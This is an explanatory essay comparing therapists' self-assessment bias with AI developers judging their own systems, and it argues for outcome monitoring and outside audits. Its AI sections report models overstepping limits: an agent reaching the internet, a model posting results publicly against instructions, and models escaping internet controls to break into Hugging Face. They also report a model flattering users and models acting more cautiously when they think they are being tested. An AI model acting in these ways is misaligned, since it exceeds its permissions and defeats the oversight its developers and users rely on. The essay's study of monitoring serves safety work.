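# Developer self-assessment bias and the case for monitoring the outcomes of deployed AI

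## What self-assessment bias and outcome monitoring mean

Self-assessment bias is the tendency to judge one's own performance more favourably than measured results warrant. Psychologists have found it in engineers, drivers, doctors and students. The most useful evidence comes from psychotherapy, because researchers can compare therapists' beliefs about their work with what happened to their patients. The proposed remedy is outcome monitoring, which means regularly measuring how patients are doing so that nobody has to rely on the therapist's impression. Both ideas are relevant to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because these companies largely decide for themselves whether a new system is fit for release and whether it is doing well after release.

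Self-assessment bias starts with the limited evidence a practitioner sees. A therapist hears what patients say in the room, including their thanks. But Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* that therapists rarely have assessments from six months or a year after treatment, so they have nothing to correct the impression they formed at the last session. Patients who recover and patients who give up both stop coming, and the two can look much alike to the therapist. In an interview, *Bruce Wampold on What Actually Makes Us Good Therapists*, Wampold complained that therapists work in private, may not talk about their cases and get no feedback on how they are doing.

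An AI developer is in a similar position with far more people. It has test scores, conversation counts, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from some users, but it seldom knows what anyone did after reading a reply. For example, two people may approve of the same confident answer about a rash, even if one of them needed hospital care.

### The terms

When a private tutor teaches a schoolchild mathematics, the *outcome* of the tutoring is how the pupil does afterwards, for example in the end-of-year exam. This is different from how satisfied the pupil is or how many lessons they take. A pupil who likes the lessons and asks for a second hour each week can still fail the exam.

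*Deterioration* is a worsening since the start of treatment or use that is larger than measurement error. Suppose a pupil scores 62 when tutoring starts in September and 59 in December. If the pupil's scores on two versions of the test taken in the same week would often differ by five marks, the three-mark drop is within measurement error and is not deterioration. A drop to 45 is deterioration, but the tutor may not have caused it, because the pupil may have fallen ill. Finding the cause would require comparing the pupil with similar pupils who had another tutor or none.

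A *base rate* is how common something is in a whole group, before anyone looks at a particular case. *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers* (Walfish, McAlister and colleagues, 2012) cites a deterioration rate of 8% among some 6,000 psychotherapy patients in routine care. At that rate, a therapist who predicts that no patient will get worse is right 92% of the time but identifies none of the patients who need attention. Personal experience is also a poor guide, because about one in eight average therapists with 25 patients each would see no deterioration purely by luck (0.92²⁵ ≈ 0.12).

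*Outcome feedback* means measuring patients' progress at regular intervals and showing the results to the therapist. Researchers also call it routine outcome monitoring, progress feedback or measurement-based care. *Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases: collecting the data, sharing them with the therapist and often with the patient, and adapting the therapy where necessary. It suggests that therapists describe the questionnaire to patients as a kind of thermometer. Like a thermometer, the questionnaire helps only if somebody reads the result and acts on it. A tutor could do the same by giving a short test every week, graphing the marks, and changing the teaching method when they fall.

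Tracey and colleagues want therapists to compare each client with how that client was a session earlier and with their other clients. They also want therapists to compare their own results with those of other therapists, which nobody can do from memory. In their view, the information from these comparisons is necessary for improving but not sufficient, because therapists also have to set aside time to test their own explanations against it.

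### People overrate their own work

The classic study of self-assessment at work is Meyer's, published in 1980. As Walfish and colleagues describe it, Meyer asked 92 engineers at the General Electric Company to compare their performance with that of other engineers in similar jobs at similar salaries. On average, the engineers placed themselves at the 78th percentile, meaning that they rated their performance above that of 78% of their peers. Only two placed themselves below the 50th percentile, although about half of the whole peer group must fall there.

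Other workplace surveys found even more lopsided self-ratings. The economists Baker, Jensen and Murphy report some of them in a 1988 passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib. In a sample of clerical and technical workers, 58% put themselves in the top tenth of their peers. Of 1,088 managers and professionals, 47% put themselves in the top twentieth, and none put themselves below the 75th percentile. In one company with 4,788 employees, supervisors gave 0.2% of staff the lowest rating and rated 94.5% "good" or "outstanding". The economists suspect that supervisors avoid giving ratings that their staff will resent. The same reluctance could limit how well internal review corrects self-assessment bias, since internal reviewers are assessing their colleagues' work.

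*Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) reviewed research from health, education and the workplace. It concluded that in many fields people's ratings of their own skill correlate only moderately or weakly with their performance, and that other people's predictions about a person are sometimes more accurate than the person's own. It described the same pattern in chief executives, who are overconfident particularly about new markets and novel projects, and who may propose acquisitions that lower their own company's share price. These executives are a closer comparison than Meyer's engineers for a company deciding whether to launch a product.

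The finding has held up, with qualifications. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled data from 124 articles with more than 950,000 participants. People rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average peer, close to what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The gap was smaller for abilities than for personality traits, and smaller in East Asian than in European-American samples.

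Zell and colleagues also separate bias from accuracy, which are easy to run together. Bias concerns the average: everyone may rate themselves too high. Accuracy concerns the order: whether the people who rate themselves higher really are better. A group could overrate itself by a constant amount and still rank its members perfectly, in which case one could simply subtract the excess. Unfortunately the ranking is weak as well. They cite an average correlation of .29 between self-rated and measured ability, which leaves more than 90% of the variation in ability unexplained. For job performance, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which pooled 128 samples, reports a correlation of only .22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. (Given how supervisors rate, some of that disagreement may be the supervisors' fault.)

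Not every study finds this bias. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* (1991) reports that employees did not inflate their self-ratings when tested under the conditions that earlier research suggested would make them most accurate. One study hardly outweighs the rest, but it suggests that the bias varies with circumstances and so might be correctable.

### Simple rules against expert judgement

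A separate line of research compares two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast, which the psychologist Paul Meehl described in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and forms an opinion, while in the statistical method, someone puts them into a fixed formula or table and accepts the answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts about 20 comparisons of the two methods in the literature of 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

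The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as type of crime, age and previous offences, favoured success for each of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. In 1941 Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale at forecasting the results of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. The scale was more accurate in every category. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, it correctly forecast the result for 85% and the psychiatrists for 49%. Missing the coming failures is the more serious mistake in a service meant to help people.

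The results of Grove and Meehl's later pooled analysis are more mixed than its reputation suggests. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the experts. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was on the order of 60% correct forecasts against 50%. So the formula clearly won in slightly under half of the studies, but it usually matched or beat the experts, even though in most studies they had all the information in the formula and more. The extra information may even have made their forecasts worse. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account of the same analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that experts did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview.

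*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that even a formula that gives every factor the same weight predicts numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, although Grove and Meehl find that properly fitted weights do better still.

A therapist's forecast about their own patient is a clinical judgement of this kind, made by someone who hopes the patient will do well. An organisation needs records of past outcomes to check a statistical rule or to find out how good its experts are. Researchers could score Burgess's tally only because they knew which of the parolees had failed.

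### How an AI model reaches the public

A language model is the AI program that writes a chatbot's replies. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the developer runs a series of checks on it. The newsletter Interconnects lists the checks used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

The series begins with *pre-release evaluation*, the tests a developer runs on an AI system before the public can use it. Some are sets of questions with known answers, such as GPQA, a public set of hard science questions. Others check for dangerous behaviour in high-risk areas. Expert testers also try the model by hand and note any replies that seem odd. The developer then runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, and compares how long people in each group stay and how often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the developer is satisfied with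 the results, it launches the new version and can then monitor what happens.

The developer judges its own work at every one of these steps. It chooses the tests and the pass mark, picks the testers, decides what the A/B test will measure, and makes the final decision. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, and users have some say through the A/B test, but only on whether they liked the reply. The tests also depend on somebody having anticipated the failure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Failures can also occur without misuse. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a 2025 version of its GPT-4o model that looked good in most tests and pleased the A/B users, but turned out to flatter people.

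The A/B test has an excellent design because it assigns users at random, as drug trials do with patients. Therapists have nothing like it in ordinary practice. It is a weak check on harm because of what the developer measures. Time spent and thumbs ratings are closer to the pupil's request for a second weekly hour than to the examination mark. Developers could learn a good deal about outcomes from the same experiment if they used a different measure.

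Monitoring after launch can mean *usage monitoring*, which studies what users and an AI system say and do in deployment, or *outcome monitoring*, which studies what happens to users and others as a result of that use. If someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking an antidepressant, the developer's records contain the question and the reply, and a reviewer can tell whether the reply was sound. But the developer can't tell from the records whether the person then stopped taking it, relapsed or called a doctor, unless the person comes back and mentions it. It is even harder to see what happens to people who never used the system, such as the target of a fraudulent letter that a user wrote with its help.

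Usage monitoring is still useful. Someone who recorded all of a tutor's lessons would learn a lot about the tutor and could catch gross misconduct immediately, but would need the pupils' exam results to know whether they had learned any mathematics.

The first question is whether health care practitioners misjudge their results, as checked against patients' measured outcomes, and whether patients do better once their therapists see the measurements. The second is whether outcome monitoring would also work for AI. A company's misjudgements may come more from commercial pressure than from the vanity that can bias an individual. A therapist can also measure change against a patient's initial complaint, starting date and first questionnaire score, whereas a chatbot user may just want a recipe, so there may be no comparable baseline.

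## Four views on who should judge whether a deployed AI system does harm

Judging whether an AI system does harm requires deciding when to collect the evidence and who should collect it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts evaluations by whether they happen before or after release and whether the developer or an outsider carries them out. Most writers on the subject want a mixture, but they disagree about which evidence should count most. Some would rely on the developer's own tests and reviews. Some want the developer to keep measuring what happens in real use. Others want outsiders to collect the data, or at least check it. Some think measuring outcomes cannot be the main safeguard, because the worst harms leave no time to learn from them.

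### Relying on the developer's tests and reviews

The people who built a system know how they trained it, where it failed in earlier tests and what safeguards surround it, and they can switch it off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out how the company uses these advantages during research, use by its staff and release to the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the arrangements in detail. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. Before public release, OpenAI runs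 further tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI would like the documentation for its training runs to reach the standard of a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a set of "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A safety case requires the developer to show why the system is safe enough, rather than just report that no test failed. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear plants.

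Developers can also act faster than an auditor who visits once a quarter. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

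Developers also sometimes stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that withholds a model isn't approving everything, but one refusal can't show how many unsafe models it would release.

The need for secrecy is another reason for developers to judge harm themselves. A published account of how someone might get help with a biological weapon could itself provide that help. Even Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who support outside audits, agree in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential.

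Outside auditors are struggling to keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks to examine a model, and that they often share a single connection that has a usage limit. The head of one testing company said that a harder cybersecurity test would require undisclosed software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

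Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this leads to the short deadlines and limited access. If Chan is right, the companies cause much of the ignorance that makes outsiders look unfit to judge, which weakens the argument for leaving the job to developers.

OpenAI's searches for harm after release also leave out some problems, such as a lonely user's worsening depression. Its investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can compare many accounts, which outside testers usually cannot do.

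### Measuring what happens in real use

Tests catch only the failures somebody anticipated, and supporters of continuous measurement doubt that anyone can anticipate what hundreds of millions of people will do. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that could work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things the existing tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post results only on the company's internal chat but posted them on a public website.

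OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reports no serious evasion since.

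The broader case assumes that AI improves gradually. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect one sudden leap to world-changing AI but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles the last, the safest way to prepare for the next is to study the current one in use, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a large jump comes after all, lessons from weaker systems will be much less useful.

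Some harms also exist only as patterns across many replies. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, imagine a writing assistant used by several teams in an organisation. Each team finds its output helpful, but over time the same narrative structures turn up in unrelated work. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time would miss this. Such a reviewer would also miss the pattern if someone turned to a chatbot for reassurance forty times a day and got a kind, sensible answer every time.

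Tests may also overstate a system's safety because the system behaves differently depending on who is testing it. The research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. Krywko reports that the models were somewhat more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. If models respond the same way to a developer's real testers, who are also AI company employees, the test results will make a model look slightly safer than it is for customers.

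Even in medicine, practice lags well behind the case for monitoring deployed AI. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for changes in the system while hospitals and other adopters check whether it is safe in use. It includes health outcomes only as a long-term ideal.

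Most of what developers now do or propose under this heading is usage monitoring. OpenAI's staff could find the long-running model's misbehaviour in a record of its actions, but this is weak evidence that they would notice harm to a user at home. OpenAI also still assessed its own work when it decided which of the missed actions were minor.

### Giving outsiders the data

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer's internal evaluation tends to fall short. Even honest developers cannot foresee all the risks of what they build. Developers also have an interest in finding their products safe, even when they can foresee the risks. A company that competes on speed must decide when its own product is too dangerous to sell, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their questions or approve a release early.

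Continuous measurement does not solve the second problem. Suppose a developer tracks ten possible harms and finds that two are increasing. Without falsifying anything, it can publish only the other eight, decide that the increases are too small to matter, or wait until after the next launch. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of even outside assessments that use confidential information. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

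Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, gave a real example in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next published in condensed form as *Moral hazard*. OpenAI's chief executive had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems. The company then published figures on how common signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis were among its users, but no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved. Adler wants regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish them for other kinds of safety data.

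Adler also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. The paper goes beyond published reports and proposes auditors who can see confidential records, interview staff and choose their own measures. Their conclusions would lapse if the system changed too much. Fortune (2026) compares AI with other high-stakes industries, which rely on inspectors, auditors and insurers so that companies do not "grade their own homework".

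There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States identified some before release, and the developers then fixed them. But the institutes tested models and did not study what happened to users. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says that nearly all AI assurance examines a model's outputs, with "little infrastructure to observe systems in use". Having outsiders run the same tests would not show what happens when systems are in use.

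Auditors are also limited by how much access they have. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception. The best current practice is at the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors who work inside a company can also lose their independence. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who join the company's Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends.

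Outside testing may change nothing, even if the auditor is candid. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that such testing needs measurement standards, a duty to fix the faults it finds and a clear division of responsibilities. Otherwise, companies may treat it as a formality.

### Preventing harm before there is an outcome to measure

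Outcome monitoring detects a harm only after it has hurt people. That may be tolerable when the harm is mild and reversible, but if an AI system helped someone cause an epidemic, even a well-run monitoring programme would detect the harm too late to prevent it.

Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with the wrong goals could do damage during training or internal testing. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls on their internet access during an internal security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it had no customers whose outcomes anyone could have monitored.

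Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, has a related doubt about having people review random samples of real AI conversations. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. He and Hobbhahn both run outside organisations that examine models, so their concern is about timing and isn't an argument for leaving everything to developers. OpenAI partly accepts this concern in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold of capability, whether or not the company intends to release it.

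Privacy is a separate objection. To learn how a user fared after a conversation, an investigator has to ask that person or link the conversation to a medical record. Skumanich and Kim favour monitoring, but they accept that invasive forms of it raise legitimate concerns about surveillance. They propose studying patterns across the whole system without identifying users or following them from one session to the next. This protects privacy, but it rules out measuring deterioration as psychotherapy researchers do, because that requires at least two measurements of the same person.

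The last objection is that people improve whatever others measure. If a regulator counted how often a chatbot gave a crisis helpline number, a developer could score perfectly by printing the number under every reply, even where it was irrelevant. Tests before release have this problem at least as much. An executive at Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on the test. A good measure of how people fare should be harder to game than a count of helpline numbers.

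### Where the views are compatible

OpenAI has argued for reviews before release and for learning from real use. It has also announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These positions are compatible. Brundage and colleagues say that audits complement a company's internal work rather than replace it, and Skumanich and Kim say that monitoring complements pre-release tests in the same way.

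The methods also suit different harms. An agent that is breaking out of its test environment has to be stopped within minutes, and only the developer can do that. If a chatbot gradually makes some of its users more isolated, speed matters less and independence matters more, because someone has to compare those users over months and report the results even if they are unwelcome.

A review before release can make later monitoring possible. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that if developers don't collect information from the start about failures and exposure (how many people used the system and in what circumstances), they may never recover it. Without exposure data, evaluators can't tell whether fifty reports of harm came from a thousand users or a hundred million. A release review could therefore require a monitoring plan, and outsiders could help choose the measures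 and alarm thresholds before anyone knows the results.

The views conflict when internal reviews and outside data disagree. If a model has passed every internal review and outside data then suggest that it is harming a small group of users, somebody has to decide whether to withdraw it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own leadership decides which safeguards a model needs, and supporters of outside checks object to leaving that decision with the developer.

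### The facts that divide them

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much privacy is worth giving up for safety, but much of it depends on six factual questions.

- How accurately do developers judge their own systems? If their forecasts usually match later results, outside checks mostly add cost and delay. Research on individuals gives reason for doubt, but a company's review process could be more accurate than one person's opinion, or less accurate if a launch is at stake.
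- Does feedback on outcomes lead to better results? If psychotherapy patients do no better when their therapists see the scores, developers may not improve much from such data either, although the data could still help outsiders hold them to account.
- Can anyone measure the harm? Ziosi and colleagues divide the information available after release into data on where companies have built a model into products, data on how people use those products, and data on impacts and incidents. The case for outcome monitoring depends on the impact data, which are hard to interpret when users have no baseline.
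- How much privacy does monitoring cost? The objection loses much of its force if volunteers or group statistics can reveal serious harms. It is much stronger if investigators need identifiable records of millions of people.
- Is there enough statistical power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a harm that really exists? A large developer has plenty of users but may know the outcomes of very few. Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests to replace monitoring that is often manual and sporadic, but no test can find a rare harm in too small a sample.
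- Are outsiders independent in practice? An auditor who needs the company's permission, money or data may be hardly freer than an employee to report bad news. The case for outside checks therefore depends on who pays the auditors, who can end their access and who can delay or edit what they publish.

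## How accurately do practitioners judge their own results?

Therapists may overrate themselves against colleagues, overestimate how many of their patients improve, or fail to notice that a particular patient is getting worse. A therapist can make one of these mistakes without making the others. Walfish and colleagues cite a study of 71 therapists in which even the most effective 10% had some patients who got worse, so therapists who correctly rate themselves as excellent still need to identify the patients they aren't helping.

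The strongest evidence is on missed patients, because researchers have compared therapists' judgments of particular patients with those patients' scores. Much of the other evidence comes from surveys in which researchers didn't check the therapists' answers.

### Ranking themselves against colleagues

Walfish and colleagues posted a survey to 500 American mental health professionals in private practice, and 129 (26%) replied. The respondents were psychologists, psychiatrists, counsellors, social workers and family therapists. They rated their overall skill and performance as a percentile among similarly qualified people in their own field. The average rating was the 80th percentile. A quarter of respondents rated themselves at the 90th or higher, and none rated themselves below the 50th.

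The 129 therapists who replied could have truly averaged the 80th percentile, even though a whole profession cannot, because they were volunteers. If they had been the best 129 of the 500 contacted, their true average would have been about the 87th percentile. But an average that high would require nearly all the weaker therapists not to have replied. The form may also have raised the answers. It gave 25% as an example of "below average", 50% as "average" and 75% as "above average", and the most common answer was 75. Some respondents may have picked a label they liked without thinking about percentiles.

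In *Factors related to psychotherapists' self-assessment when treating anxiety and other disorders*, Parker and Waller (2014) found a smaller bias in Britain. On a scale from 0 (poorest) to 100 (best), with 50 as average, their 195 clinicians rated themselves at 65.7 on average, and a few put themselves below 50. Parker and Waller suggest that cultural differences between the two countries may explain the smaller bias. Another possible reason is that they recruited about half of their sample at training workshops, where people may be more aware of what they have yet to learn.

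The latest of these surveys gave a result much closer to the American one. Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, asked 229 Austrian psychotherapists to compare themselves with all others in the country who had similar experience. The average rating was 79, and again nobody rated themselves below 50. The average was still 78 when they compared themselves with therapists trained in the same approach, whose work they presumably know better. Self-ratings did not differ among the four main schools of therapy.

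None of these researchers measured how the respondents' patients fared. The surveys can show that too many people claim to be above average, but not which of them are wrong or whether those who rate themselves highest are the best.

In a 2006 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues found 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure of their competence. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and 7 showed a positive one. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

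Parker and Waller report that Brosan and colleagues found a similar pattern when independent raters judged cognitive therapists. The less competent therapists overrated themselves more. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a person at the bottom of a scale can only err upwards. Competence also differs from outcome, since a doctor may know the right treatment and still have patients who don't take it.

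### Knowing which problems they treat well

A therapist might misjudge their overall rank but still know that they are good with depression and weak with addiction. That knowledge would be useful because patients often choose a therapist from directories where therapists list their own specialities. In *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness* (2023), Constantino, Boswell and colleagues tested therapists' views of their own strengths and weaknesses against patients' records.

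The researchers studied 50 therapists in the American Midwest, using the records of 1,363 past patients, about 27 for each therapist. The patients filled in a questionnaire before and after treatment that covered 12 areas, such as depression, sleep and substance misuse. For each area, the researchers estimated how much each patient should have improved, given how ill they were at the start and other circumstances. They classed a therapist as effective if the average patient reliably improved more than expected, ineffective if the average patient improved less than expected, and neutral otherwise. The therapists, who did not know these results, rated their own effectiveness in each area on a seven-point scale.

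In 11 of the 12 areas, the therapists did no better than chance at predicting whether they were effective, neutral or ineffective. The exception was psychosis, where most of the neutral therapists correctly rated themselves as neutral, but only one of the 12 effective or ineffective therapists rated themselves correctly.

Constantino and colleagues also report that 82% of the therapists overrated themselves at treating anxiety and 76% at treating depression. These figures probably exaggerate the bias, because the researchers counted an answer of "usually effective" as a claim to do better than expected. A therapist whose anxious patients recover about as often as other therapists' patients could honestly choose "usually effective" and be counted as overrating themselves.

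In five of the 12 areas, most therapists classed themselves correctly, but this was easy. The average therapist had about 1.5 strengths and 0.5 weaknesses, so a therapist who answered "neutral" every time would typically have been right in about ten areas. With so few real strengths and weaknesses, a study of 50 therapists could also have missed a modest degree of self-knowledge.

The therapists had definite ideas about what they were good at, but these ideas did not match the records. In *Clinicians Self-Judgment of Effectiveness* (2016), 92% of the variation in the ratings was between problem areas for the same therapist. Boswell and Constantino had expected, when planning the research, that most therapists would see themselves as generalists.

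One might suspect that the records were wrong and the therapists right. A randomised trial with 48 of the same therapists makes this less likely. The researchers assigned 99 patients to therapists whose records were good for those patients' main problems, and 119 patients to therapists in the usual way. The matched patients improved more, by 0.75 standard deviations, which is a medium-to-large effect. If the recorded strengths had been noise, matching on them should have achieved nothing. (One of the researchers founded the company that owns the questionnaire.)

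Therapists may know their own techniques better than they know the results. In an exploratory study of seven clinicians and 30 clients, reported in Castonguay (2017), the clinicians predicted fairly accurately after the third session which types of technique they would use with a client. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because therapists can observe their own techniques directly.

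### Estimating how many patients improve

Walfish and colleagues also asked their respondents what percentage of their clients got better, stayed the same or got worse. On average, respondents believed that 77% got better and 3.66% got worse, and 47.7% of respondents said that none of their clients got worse. Parker and Waller asked similar questions, as did Probst and colleagues. The table compares the three sets of beliefs with results from routine care that Parker and Waller cite.

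| | Improved or recovered | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American therapists' estimate | 77% | 19% | 3.7% |
| British therapists' estimate | 82% | 15% | 4.0% |
| Austrian therapists' estimate | 88% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Measured: about 6,000 patients in varied settings | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Measured: cognitive behaviour therapy | 48% | 48% | 2–3% |
| Measured: therapy for depression | 73% | 25% | 2% |

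The British clinicians ranked themselves less highly among their peers than the Americans did, but they were just as optimistic about their patients. Overrating one's rank and overrating one's results are therefore separate errors. A therapist who doesn't claim to be better than others may still overestimate their own results by assuming that everybody's patients do well.

The evidence that therapists underestimate deterioration is weaker than it first appears because it depends on using 8% as the true rate, and Walfish and colleagues note that the rate ranged from 3% to 14% between settings. The American estimate of 3.66% is within that range, and the British estimate is higher than the rate in the study of cognitive behaviour therapy. Even the therapists who reported no deterioration might have been right. If the true rate in their practices was 3% and each had 25 clients in mind, about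 47% of them would have had no clients get worse (0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47).

The gap is larger for patients who don't change. Therapists put them at 10% to 19% of the total, but the measured figures range from 25% to 57%. Definitions may explain some of this, since a therapist may count a slightly happier patient as improved while a researcher requires a change larger than measurement error. The patients may also differ. Lambert's *Outcome in Psychotherapy* (2013) reports that people in routine care attended only about four sessions on average, and that about two thirds of patients improve in clinical trials, where treatment lasts longer. Private clients who stay for months might do as well as the trial patients. But all three surveys found therapists more optimistic than even the trial results justify.

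In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues compared therapists' forecasts with the same patients' results, which avoided the problem of choosing a benchmark. Walfish and colleagues report that the therapists expected 91% of the patients to do well and that 40% did.

### Spotting the patient who is getting worse

Hannan's study was mainly meant to test whether therapists could tell which patients would leave treatment worse off. Lambert describes it most fully in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). The patients regularly filled in the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 180, where higher scores mean more distress. A rise of 14 points or more counts as deterioration.

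After every session for three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals predicted whether the client they had just seen would end treatment worse off than at the start. They also judged whether the client was worse off that day than at the start.

The therapists knew that this was a contest between experienced therapists, trainees and a statistical method, and that their answers would have no consequences for the clients. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate and gave them the OQ-45's definition of deterioration, but did not show them the scores. The researchers then followed all 550 clients to the end of treatment.

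Forty of the 550 clients deteriorated. The therapists had predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made that correct prediction, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse.

The algorithm, which compares a client's scores with those of earlier clients who started out equally distressed, did far better than the therapists. Published figures differ because they count its alarms at different points in treatment. By the third session it had identified 85% of the clients who deteriorated, or 34 if the percentage refers to all 40. Lambert reports that it identified 36 of the 40 using data from the same period as the therapists' predictions. By the end of treatment it had identified all 40.

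The therapists' one is fairly compared with the algorithm's 36. The 100% figure means little because by then the algorithm had the final score, which the researchers also used to decide whether the client had deteriorated.

The comparison of 36 with one is unfair to the therapists. The algorithm used clients' answers to the OQ-45 to predict their later answers, and the therapists could not see any of them. The comparison therefore tested the value of having the scores as well as that of the formula, and therapists with the scores might have done much better. The figure of 36 also leaves out false alarms, so an algorithm that flagged all 550 clients would have scored a perfect 40. Lambert reports that in later research with the same system, 20% to 40% of patients went off track, several times the proportion who usually deteriorate. Lambert, who co-wrote both this study and the Walfish survey,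 has a financial interest as a partner in the company that sells the OQ-45.

Even so, the therapists named only three of the 550 clients as failing, when the rate they had been given implied about 44. They also misjudged how clients were doing at the time. According to Lambert, in nearly 40% of cases therapists thought a client had improved when the client was reporting more symptoms than at the start.

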